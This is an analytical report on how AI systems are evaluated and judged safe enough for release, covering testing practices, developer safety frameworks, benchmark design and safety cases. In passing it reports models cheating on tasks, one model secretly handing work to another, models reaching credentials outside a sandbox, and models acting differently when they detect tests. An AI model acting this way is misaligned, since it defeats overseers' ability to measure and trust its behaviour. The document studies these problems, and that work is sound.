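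With these records, an auditor could look for systems that became pilots shortly before a deadline. Timing alone would prove little, because a deadline also prompts honest agencies to review their lists and correct mistakes. The auditor would also need to check whether each system's use shrank when its label changed. If ICE still had as many officers scanning as many plates after the license plate tool became a "pilot", it would be hard to argue that the tool had gone back to a limited trial.

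## When an AI system counts as evaluated

People who agree on a model's deployment date could still disagree about whether it had been evaluated by then. A model is evaluated in the loose sense once somebody has run tests on it. Under a stricter definition, the tests count only if they apply to the version people will use and to what they will use it for, and if some result could have changed the decision to release it.

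OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) reports "extensive safety evaluations prior to deployment", which fits either reading.

The loose reading has the advantage that an outsider can use test logs to check whether the tests took place. It is harder to check whether a result could have changed the decision, because that depends on what people would have done if the result had been different. A developer can make a claim about this credible only by committing, before testing, to a rule for how the results will affect the decision.

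### Which version did they test?

Developers often keep changing a model until shortly before release, so outside testers may get an early version. In March 2026 the nonprofit METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview for a limited time. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. (The time horizon is roughly how long human experts take on tasks that the model completes half the time.) The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also tested an early version first. The blog post *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* says the institute later found a substantial gap between that version's abilities and the final one's, so its first results were a poor guide to the final model.

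*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard under which developers would have to state whether any version they tested was identical to the released one. If none was, they would have to estimate how far the abilities of the tested and released versions differ, which they could do by running one sufficiently hard benchmark on both. Early versions tend to be less capable, so tests on them often understate the danger of the released system.

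### Safeguards, tools and effort

A model can also produce different results with its safeguards on and off. Testers need to know whether they are measuring what an ordinary user will encounter or what someone who defeats the safeguards could do, and this can be hard to tell from outside. On a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam, Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks. It flagged science questions as biology or cybersecurity and handed them mid-task to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the switch appeared in a separate log and not in the answer. Anyone who hadn't read the log would have credited Fable 5 with some of Opus's work. The evaluators noticed the switch and gave separate results for the tasks Fable 5 had done alone.

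Testers cannot safely use a model's results with safeguards to predict its results without them, or vice versa. McCaslin and colleagues note that OpenAI's o1 scored higher on two chemical and biological tests with its safeguards than without them, perhaps because the training that removes refusals also damages a model's abilities.

Testers then have to decide how much effort to put into drawing out a model's full abilities, which they call elicitation. They can give the model tools such as web search, rewrite the prompts, allow several attempts or retrain it for the task. McCaslin and colleagues cite research which found that a single technique of this kind can raise a model's scores enough to rival those of much larger models. A low score may therefore mean that the model lacks an ability or that the testers stopped too early, and a developer hoping to release the model has little reason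 to find out which.

The format of a test can matter as much as the effort put into it. OpenAI's report on its o3 model included a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, in which the model had to pick one correct answer to each question. o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* compares this with a harder format, in which the model had to find every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Someone who read only OpenAI's report could have concluded that the new model was no better at virology. The test's designers recommended the harder format only after the report came out, so OpenAI hadn't ignored their advice.

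Scoring rules can make an even larger difference. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave it unusually good access, including the final version, a "railfree" version (apparently one with fewer restrictions) and the model's raw reasoning. The model sometimes cheated on the tasks. According to eWEEK's July 2026 article, the model's time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. The higher figure is beyond the range in which METR trusts its test. Counting cheating as failure seems right for judging whether a model can complete tasks without cheating. But a model that cheats skillfully may be more dangerous, so the lower figure could be falsely reassuring about some risks.

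### One week or four

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the EU's Code of Practice considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most model evaluations. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. With three weeks or less, testers usually can't design new tests or rerun failed ones, so they often find only the obvious problems.

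More time for testing delays the launch, and if the developer keeps changing the model during those 20 days, the testers may end up with thorough results for a version nobody will use. Testers could avoid this by starting early and saving the last few days to repeat the most important tests on the final version.

Testers' access to a model limits what they can do. Most outside evaluators get what Charnock and colleagues call black-box access, which lets them send the model questions and read its answers. White-box access also lets them inspect the model's internal calculations and retrain it, which can uncover dangerous abilities that questioning misses.

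The developer's own staff also need time to consider the results, because results that arrive the night before a launch are unlikely to affect it. Some past releases allowed the safety team only hours or days, so McCaslin and colleagues want reports to state how long the team had before release.

### Who tests, and who approves the report

METR opened its report on GPT-5.6 Sol by disclosing that it had signed a nondisclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. Readers can't rule out that OpenAI changed something, though the disclosure doesn't show that it did. If a system card says only "external experts tested the model", readers have no way to know that the developer may have had to approve what those experts published.

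METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It has also tested some models after release without the developer's involvement, including DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. These tests are more independent, but they come too late to affect the release. To test a model before release, an evaluator needs the developer's cooperation.

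Developers can also withdraw that cooperation from one version to the next. UK AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 but didn't get Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to eWEEK's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Anthropic had paused some outside cybersecurity tests after an incident that it blamed partly on failures in security controls, but eWEEK doesn't establish why Anthropic treated the two versions differently. A customer buying 5.1 could easily take too much reassurance from the true statement that UK AISI has tested Mythos 5.

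Public reports often lack the detail to settle such questions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that system cards frequently mention outside evaluators only in general terms, with little about their methods, although some evaluators publish more themselves.

### What result would have stopped the release?

According to the comparison of the o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reports, none of them specified what evidence would have changed its conclusion about chemical and biological risk. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests, but not how it would combine the results. McCaslin and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a better rule. A model would move up a risk level if it met at least three of five conditions, such as beating the average human expert on two or more benchmarks. The developer would give the list of conditions to two government institutes before testing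 began.

Some evaluations change decisions. Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview that it had restricted the model to partners, instead of making it generally available, because of the large increase in the model's capabilities. This is good evidence that Anthropic's evaluations weren't a formality, even if outsiders couldn't have predicted the decision from a published rule.

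Other cases are harder to judge. In the card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behavior from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, and released the model, which may well have been reasonable. For Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic had judged that the model didn't cross its threshold for helping to create novel biological or chemical weapons, though it called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". This candor is useful, but readers still can't tell how much worse the evidence would have had to be for Anthropic to decide otherwise.

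### GPT-4.1 and the word "frontier"

A developer can also decide that a model doesn't need a published evaluation. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model, which roughly means one at the leading edge of capability. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported the decision, along with criticism from Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology that companies were using technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish evaluations of powerful new models. OpenAI did publish a system card that month for two new reasoning models, the *o3 and o4-mini System Card*.

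SplxAI, a company that sells security testing, set up GPT-4.1 as a financial adviser with 11 security rules and ran more than 1,000 simulated cases. GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as the older GPT-4o to go off topic and allow intentional misuse, according to CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*. SplxAI had reused instructions written for the older model and got better results after spending four to five hours on new ones. One of its researchers, Dominik Jurinčić, expected many businesses to switch models without doing that work.

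OpenAI replied by pointing CyberScoop to its safety framework, which focuses on severe harms and on releases with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" that existing safeguards don't cover. It also cited a 2023 post promising to prioritize testing models "more powerful than the current industry frontier". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accepted that people could disagree about whether fine-tuned models need testing. He thought dropping such a commitment was better than keeping it without following it, but he wanted OpenAI to be clearer that it had dropped it.

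OpenAI's reply is fairly strong for catastrophic risks, because a model weaker than one already assessed probably adds little danger. It doesn't address the concern of SplxAI, which tested whether a business chatbot obeys its instructions. A model can be worse at that even if it is far from the frontier. Jurinčić thought OpenAI's distinction was consistent but hard to reconcile with its marketing of GPT-4.1 as a kind of successor to GPT-4o.

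OpenAI did test GPT-4.1, despite the missing report. In May 2025 it opened a public page of safety results that included the model, though Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* pointed out that OpenAI runs the tests and chooses what to show. For GPT-5.1, a later incremental model, OpenAI published an addendum to an existing system card with updated baseline safety results. It could have done the same for GPT-4.1, so that customers had safety results to read on the day they switched.

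### Does the test resemble the use?

Some developers try to make their tests resemble real use. OpenAI used the pattern of conversations with an earlier model to estimate that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's outputs would not violate its harassment policy, even without its other safeguards. That leaves about 466 violations per million outputs. An estimate like this is more useful than a score on deliberately difficult prompts, because customers can multiply the violation rate by the number of outputs they expect. But it assumes that people will use the new model much as they used the old one.

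Tests of AI agents often use another AI model to play the customer. Caban cites a study in which an agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Caban also cites an analysis of nearly 195,000 questions from public benchmarks, which found none about abilities such as evading human oversight or self-replication. Developers have private tests for some of these abilities, but a model could do well on all the public questions without anyone learning whether it has them.

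A test of the model alone can't show how people will respond to it. In the hiring example from Holmes and colleagues, busy staff may read only the first few applications on the software's ranked list, so the order could decide who gets a job even if the scores are accurate. Models may also detect that they are being tested and behave differently, which makes test results a weaker guide to their behavior in real use.

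### Why disengagement reports can't rank self-driving cars

Companies that run self-driving cars have had to report data from real use for years. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) examine three sources of such data and argue that data collected for a regulator usually can't support claims that one company's cars are safer than another's.

In California, companies testing self-driving cars on public roads have reported their mileage and disengagements, when the automated system stops driving or a human takes over. The state's motor vehicle department says the reports aren't meant for comparing companies. Each company chooses its own vehicles, routes and conditions. The reports have left out testing in other states, on private roads and in simulation, and companies have faced different requirements after moving from testing to deployment. California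 has also changed its reporting rules, so even one company's figures may not be comparable over time.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration requires reports of certain crashes involving automated driving and driver-assistance systems. Crashes are closer to what people mean by safety, but the first reports may be incomplete or unverified, and several reports can describe the same crash. Some companies also have better access to crash information than others, which can make them look worse. Most importantly, the counts aren't adjusted for mileage, so a company that drives more will tend to report more crashes even if its cars are equally safe.

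The third source is studies that do account for mileage. Kusano and colleagues compared Waymo's crashes over 7.14 million driverless miles with benchmarks for human drivers. Lin and colleagues consider this stronger evidence, but it depends on how the researchers built the benchmarks and applies only to places and conditions like those in which Waymo drove. Severe crashes are also so rare that demonstrating a difference in safety can take hundreds of millions of miles.

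A reporting rule can reverse the ranking of two companies. In an invented example, each company drives 100,000 miles, one mostly in cities and the other mostly on highways.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| City miles | 90,000 | 10,000 |
| City disengagements | 180 (2 per 1,000 miles) | 40 (4 per 1,000 miles) |
| Highway miles | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| Highway disengagements | 2 (0.2 per 1,000 miles) | 36 (0.4 per 1,000 miles) |
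| All disengagements | 182 (1.82 per 1,000 miles) | 76 (0.76 per 1,000 miles) |

If the regulator asks only for totals, B looks more than twice as good. If it asks for separate city and highway figures, A's rate is half of B's on both. A looks worse in the totals only because it does most of its driving where driving is hard. Even the separate figures don't prove that A's cars are safer, since B may tell its drivers to take over at the slightest doubt.

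Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract", a set of conditions to meet before using such data to compare systems. Evaluators should start from the claim they want to make, rather than from the data they have, and check that the recorded events reflect the ability in question. They should specify how much opportunity each system had to fail, such as miles driven, and which places and conditions the claim covers. They must also document how events are recorded, who controls the data, how they built the comparison and how independent the evaluation is.

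The last condition is hard to meet because the company running a system usually has the best data and an interest in the result. For example, Waymo's mileage records made the study of its crashes possible. The paper recommends keeping companies involved but requiring them to be open about their methods, with independent replication where possible. It also recommends that developers plan data collection before deployment, because unrecorded information may be impossible to recover.

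The paper is an argument about what existing data can support. It contains no new safety figures, and nobody has yet tried the contract. Its warning about exposure applies directly to AI models, since a developer with a billion users will receive more complaints than one with a million. But AI models have no obvious equivalent of a mile. Ten minutes of chat and ten hours of unsupervised programming could each count as one "use", though far more can go wrong during the programming.

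### Why developers don't test and publish everything

Developers can fairly reply that nobody can test a model for every use. A model accepts almost any text, so even a huge test covers a tiny fraction of what users will type. OpenAI's experience with its long-running model showed that use can reveal faults that earlier tests missed. The strict reading of "evaluated" doesn't require testing every use, but someone still has to choose which uses matter most.

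Publishing results can also be dangerous. A sample question about making a virus more harmful might teach a reader something, and an account of how testers got around a safeguard shows readers how to do it again. Published questions can also end up in later models' training data. Outside access carries risks too. Charnock and colleagues note that someone who can see the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words might be able to infer its size and parts of its design. They think companies can manage most of these risks with technical controls and the kinds of safeguards other industries use, though setting them up takes staff time.

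Developers may also prefer to weigh all the evidence together rather than commit to a rule while the science is young. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* accepts this and recommends only that developers give an indicative list of results that would raise concern, which they could revise.

These are good reasons to withhold some details. They don't explain leaving out which version the testers had, whether its safeguards were on or how many days the work took, because that information wouldn't help anyone build a weapon.

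### A checklist for evaluation reports

The STREAM standard is meant to get such details into every report. McCaslin and colleagues drew up its 28 criteria with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, academia and AI companies. A report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. Under STREAM, a report is sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it satisfies all 28. A developer can withhold hazardous details without losing points if it shares them with an independent body and that body vouches for them in the report.

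The standard uses deliberately specific questions. For example, it checks whether a report describes the experience of the people who wrote the test questions and states whether anyone independently reviewed the answers, rather than whether it describes how the test was developed. This makes the standard harder to satisfy with a few general sentences.

Three of STREAM's authors applied it to the spring 2025 reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria they compared, 16 were partly or fully met by at least one report. No single report came close to that on any one test. Gemini's best result was 5 of 19 applicable criteria. The graders were using their own rubric, which didn't exist when the companies wrote their reports, but they invited the companies to dispute the grades.

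Google's report left out a comparison with human experts, so its chart showed only that Gemini 2.5 Pro was somewhat better than earlier Gemini models. The paper added experts' scores from other studies. Gemini was ahead of the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the other three, though the experts had faced a harder format on one test.

STREAM grades only the reporting, so a badly designed test can get full marks if the developer describes it honestly. It also covers only one kind of test for chemical and biological risks. A newer scheme, *Evaluation Cards* (2026), asks whether the developer tested earlier versions without reporting the results, which a polished report can easily hide. It also asks for a timeline of who received results at each stage. Outsiders would have trouble checking the answers, but a company would take a greater risk by giving a specific false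 answer than by saying nothing.

### What would settle the dispute

Part of the disagreement is about what "evaluated" means. Developers could avoid much of this by describing the testing and how its results could have affected the release. For example, a developer could write, "Outside testers had an earlier version for six days, with safeguards off, and a score above 60% would have delayed the release."

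Researchers could measure how often the missing details matter. Developers could repeat their main tests on each released model and publish how many conclusions changed. They could give one team a week with a model and another team a month, then compare their findings. They could also register in advance which results would delay a release, so that outsiders could later check how often those results occurred and how the company responded.

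There is too little evidence yet to say that conclusions almost never change between versions or with more time. If that were so, the loose reading would be good enough for most purposes and the strict one would mainly add work. In UK AISI's tests of Mythos Preview, the version made a substantial difference. SecureBio's planned rerun of its GPT-5.5 tests on the released model would provide another comparison.

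## When an AI system counts as safe enough

Releasing a model is a yes-or-no decision, so the developer has to decide whether the model is safe enough. But safety comes in degrees and depends on circumstances. A chatbot that is safe enough for drafting letters may be unsafe for a suicidal teenager, and a model that was hard to misuse in March may be easy to misuse in June because someone has published a way around its safeguards. If a developer calls a model "safe" without naming the use, the risk and the period, readers have to guess what the claim covers.

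A developer can still report a milestone if the milestone is the decision itself. For example, it could write, "On May 1 our safety officer approved this model for general release, judging the risk of weapons misuse acceptable with these safeguards on." That approval either happened or didn't, though the officer's judgment could be wrong and a later judgment could replace it.

### How three developers decide

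Under the large developers' safety frameworks, a developer must apply certain safeguards if a model crosses a threshold, and named people then judge whether those safeguards are enough. The table compares the July 8, 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
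|---|---|---|---|
| Words that trigger a higher level | A model can "significantly help" people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons | "High": could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm" | Without safeguards, a model may pose a "heightened risk of severe harm" |
| What must follow | Protections at least as strong as the current ones; stronger industry-wide measures are only recommendations | Safeguards before release at "High", and during development at "Critical" | A review of the safety argument before outside release, and before some large-scale internal use |
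| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | An internal governance body |
| How the rules change | Those two officials propose changes and the board approves them | OpenAI revises them, and may adjust requirements if a rival releases a risky model without comparable safeguards | Google revises them; this was the third version in 16 months |

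All three thresholds depend on words of degree, and insiders at each company decide whether a model has crossed them. Two honest people could disagree about whether a model's help is "significant", so the "who decides" row matters more here than it would for a speed limit.

"Safe enough" can also mean no more dangerous than what competitors already offer. Anthropic calls this marginal risk. If such an argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's policy requires approval from its board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission. The reasoning is sensible up to a point, since withholding a model does little good if an equally dangerous one is freely available. But if every developer reasoned this way, each could cite the others' models to justify releasing its own, even as the total risk rose.

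This problem led Anthropic to rewrite its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. The May 2025 version allowed the company to deploy a model only if the model was far enough from the thresholds or had the required safeguards. The current version separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". GovAI, a research institute on AI governance, judged in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that it was better to be honest about constraints than to retain promises the company wouldn't follow in practice. GovAI also worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

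### Rules that move

Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February 24 and July 8, 2026. It publishes each version with a list of changes, so outsiders can at least see what changed. Some changes correct mistakes. In 2024, for instance, Anthropic (2026) admitted finishing a round of evaluations three days late, under a rule that defined the interval ambiguously. The company clarified the definition and extended the interval from three months to six, because rushing made the tests worse.

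Other changes are harder to interpret. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. Anthropic said the relevant danger came from many people getting around a model's safeguards, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through a stolen model. That may well be right, but a company that couldn't meet its old standard would also have had a reason to narrow it, and the timing alone can't show which explanation is true.

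### Two ways to double progress

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. In February 2026, it applied to models that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the pace of AI progress or the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic specified that it meant the pace of progress.

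The two readings can give opposite answers. Anthropic's example starts with a normal year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 9×. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, a gain of 9 × 9 = 81×. If AI makes researchers twice as productive, and they fit two years of work on algorithms into one while computing power grows as before, the gain is 3 × 9 = 27×, or only one and a half normal years of progress (27 = 9^1.5). The model has then crossed the threshold on the productivity reading but is well short of it on the other.

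Anthropic revised the threshold again in July. Someone had asked whether it would be met if AI did much of the research but overall progress stayed level because other sources of progress were declining. The company decided that this would not count, since the threshold is meant for progress that keeps accelerating. It conceded that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize".

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two official statements Anthropic made about the same threshold in November. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, though with some uncertainty. On November 10, it told investors in a securities filing that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

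Both statements can be true, because the card is about one model, the filing is about the company, and the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic can "observe or expect". Including expectations makes sense, because a slowdown ordered after the acceleration shows up in the data would come too late. But outsiders haven't seen the forecast, so they can't check it. The evaluator METR, which had read an unredacted report, calculated from its figures that progress had already sped up by a factor of 1.97. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by mid-July.

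Meeting this threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to halt development. Its plans include keeping logs of all critical AI development and searching them for signs of sabotage, doing ambitious research on security, and publishing externally reviewed reports on its progress.

### Did GPT-5.3-Codex need more safeguards?

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI was more cautious in the system card, where it said it was treating the model as "High" without "definitive evidence" that it had reached that level.

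Five days after the release, Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 by not following its own safety framework. The framework called for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards.

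OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". In the system card, OpenAI had interpreted the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. It had judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. The state does not appear to have published a ruling on the complaint.

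OpenAI's reading has a plausible rationale, since a model that can't work alone for long has less opportunity to sabotage anything. The dispute is also about missing precautions, not about harm the model did. The weakness in OpenAI's position is that it explained the rule in the same document that applied it, so nobody outside the company could have known beforehand that autonomy would decide the matter. If a developer can settle an ambiguity in its framework on release day, a law that requires it to follow that framework constrains it much less than people reading the law probably expect.

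OpenAI's thresholds sometimes delay its work. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the company had paused some internal work on its Astra model, which had reached the "Critical" level, until it could add stronger security controls.

### Is a draft a framework?

A developer can also leave it unclear whether it has a safety framework. At the 2024 summit in Seoul, Elon Musk's company xAI joined other developers in promising to publish one by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. That month xAI published an eight-page document marked "draft", which applied only to unspecified future models, and said it would release a revised version within three months. It missed that deadline and published a finished framework in August 2025, after releasing its Grok 4 model in July.

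On a literal reading, xAI kept its promise, because it had published something about safety by the deadline. The main problem with its draft framework is that it covered no existing model. Governments wanted frameworks so that developers would have rules for the models they were releasing, and xAI had none in force when it needed them. A draft that governed real decisions would have been useful, since every developer revises its framework. A promise to have a framework "published and in effect for all models released after February 10" would have been much harder to satisfy with a draft.

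### What safety benchmarks measure

Frameworks depend on tests, many of which are benchmarks with fixed questions and a score. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 benchmarks meant to help prevent or reduce harm from AI. The researchers coded each benchmark by hand for the kinds of risk it covers, how it quantifies them, and how it connects its scores to the real world. Because of the hand coding, they advise treating their counts as indications of trends.

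Only 79 of the benchmarks, or 38%, explicitly based their definitions or measures on an established framework, outside regulation or social standard. Such a basis is neither necessary nor sufficient for a benchmark to be valid, but without one, readers have little information to help them judge whether the designers' idea of harm matches their own.

Of the 210 benchmarks, 170 test for risks that researchers have already identified, using triggers chosen in advance, and 143 use single exchanges rather than conversations. Scoring in 166 of them relies mainly or entirely on the share of answers that pass or fail, so a rude joke counts as much as instructions for a weapon. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels.

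Yu and colleagues make ten recommendations. Benchmark designers should document what their benchmark leaves out, search for new kinds of failure, and test for well-known weaknesses of machine learning, such as poor performance on unfamiliar data. They should adjust failure rates for how often people make each kind of request, justify their severity scales, and report uncertainty. To connect scores with real harm, they should define each harm and say whose values the definition reflects, record the exact versions they used, draw on real conversations, and keep revising the benchmark with help from the people affected.

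The adjustment for frequency is simple:

estimated exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests of that kind

Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 84.8% of requests for sexual content. In a large collection of real chats, self-harm made up about 0.05% of requests and sexual content about 5.9%. The paper's formula multiplies each category's share of requests by its non-refusal rate, which gives roughly 1 unrefused request in 100,000 for self-harm and 900 in 100,000 for sexual content. Exposure differs by a factor of about 800, even though the refusal rates look fairly similar. The paper's table gives a lower figure for sexual content, which doesn't match its formula. The self-harm failures could still matter more, because this calculation leaves out severity.

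Yu and colleagues also tried their approach on chatbots' answers to American teenagers in distress. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below the standard for a good answer 12.5% of the time. Yet the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times higher for GPT-5.6 Sol, largely because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. The estimate depends on assumptions about how often teenagers ask, and it doesn't count actual cases of harm. It does show that two models whose answers are equally safe can differ in how much harm they could cause.

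### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a tester runs 300 trials and sees no failures. If the system fails on a fraction p of its uses and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. At a failure rate of 1%, the chance of seeing none in 300 trials is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. A tester who wants 95% confidence can rule out failure rates of 1% and above, but not rates slightly below 1%. This limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials without a failure.

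| Clean trials | Highest failure rate still possible at 95% confidence | Failures a day at that rate, with 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | About 1% | Up to 100,000 |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | Up to 10,000 |
| 30,000 | About 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | Up to 1,000 |
| 30 million | About 1 in 10 million | Up to 1 |

These figures are upper limits on the failure rate, not estimates of it. The true rate could be zero, but the tester hasn't shown that it is. A single failure raises the number of trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 from 30,000 to about 47,000.

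The calculation assumes that each trial provides new information. Suppose the 300 trials are ten requests, each reworded 30 times, and all versions of a request succeed or fail together. The tester then effectively has only ten trials, and the failure rate could be as high as 26%. The calculation also assumes that the tester notices every failure. If an automatic judge misses half of them, the failure rate could be as high as about 2% even when no failures are recorded in 300 trials.

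Rare harms are harder to test for. If one request in a million asks for help with a biological weapon, 30,000 requests drawn at random have only a 3% chance of including even one. A tester who finds no failures in that sample learns almost nothing about how the model handles such requests. Testers can write the requests themselves to learn how often the model fails when someone asks, but they still need separate evidence about how often people ask and how much damage one answer could do.

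A model has no fixed failure rate when people deliberately try to cause harm with it. A prompt that defeats its safeguards might never come up by chance in a billion ordinary conversations, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time and post it online for others. For example, a random sample of customers' questions would probably have missed the UK AI Security Institute's universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5.

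Finally, the failure rate has to stay the same after the test. It may change if the developer updates the model or connects it to new tools, or if the model acts differently when it detects a test. The arithmetic is useful for common, accidental faults, such as a shopping assistant misquoting prices, but a developer needs another kind of argument for catastrophic risks.

### Safety cases

Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries often make that argument in a safety case, which uses structured reasoning and evidence to show that a system is acceptable for a particular use in particular conditions. For an AI model, the main claim might be that it is unlikely to help a novice make a weapon when the developer hosts it with certain safeguards. Supporting claims might be that the model lacks key knowledge, that filters block most requests for that knowledge, and that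 staff would notice repeated attempts. Each of these needs its own evidence.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) follows this pattern in its section on misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend. The section has eight numbered claims. The first is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and another is that the company has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong. Anthropic argues that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, based on its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, its training of the current models, and tests of their behavior.

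A safety case argues step by step that a system is safe for a particular use under stated conditions. Someone who disagrees can point to the step that fails, which is hard to do with "we tested the model extensively and judge it safe". A safety case can also use evidence that a failure rate can't capture, such as a physical barrier or a limit on who gets access. Because it states the use and the conditions, people can tell when it no longer applies. For example, a case that relied on the developer's filters no longer applies if the developer publishes the model's weights.

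The usual objection to safety cases is that the people who write them want approval, so they begin with the conclusion that the system is safe and look for evidence to support it. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance plane caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The plane had a safety case with extensive documentation, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people responsible for the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for decades, and had missed the serious dangers in its design.

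Dividing an argument into claims can also make it look stronger than it is. Four reasons to think a model has no hidden goals are weaker evidence than they seem if they share a flaw. Anthropic's experience with earlier models and its tests of current ones both depend on its ability to detect misalignment, so a model good at hiding its goals could undermine both. Anthropic lists such possibilities among the report's limitations, including that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

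One remedy is to ask someone other than the developer to challenge the case that a system is safe. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) did this for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, although they called their review "relatively lightweight" and based it only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions. The company's report also includes a review by Claude, the model family whose safety the report assesses, which is an interesting experiment but is hardly independent.

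### What "low" means for Claude Mythos 5.2

When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from the model's misalignment as "low". The rating covers cases where the model acts against Anthropic's intentions with very serious results, for example by sabotaging safety research inside the company. It doesn't cover everyday mistakes, such as deleting a customer's files, or people misusing the model to make weapons, which Anthropic assesses separately.

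*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk from the models of summer 2025 at "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic had raised its rating to "low" by August 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept that rating in September, building on the argument in the August report.

For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic added evidence from early use of the model, automated audits and tests that gave the model a chance to misbehave. In one set of tests, the company put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a restricted environment meant to contain them. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Mythos 5, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026).

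This is a big improvement on Mythos 5, but Mythos 5.2 may be better at recognizing tests. In 43% of transcripts from Anthropic's automated audits, a judge concluded from Mythos 5.2's internal workings that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had affected a real choice. The share was 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behavior. If the model behaves better when it suspects a test, the 3.1% is too low, and nobody outside Anthropic can tell by how much.

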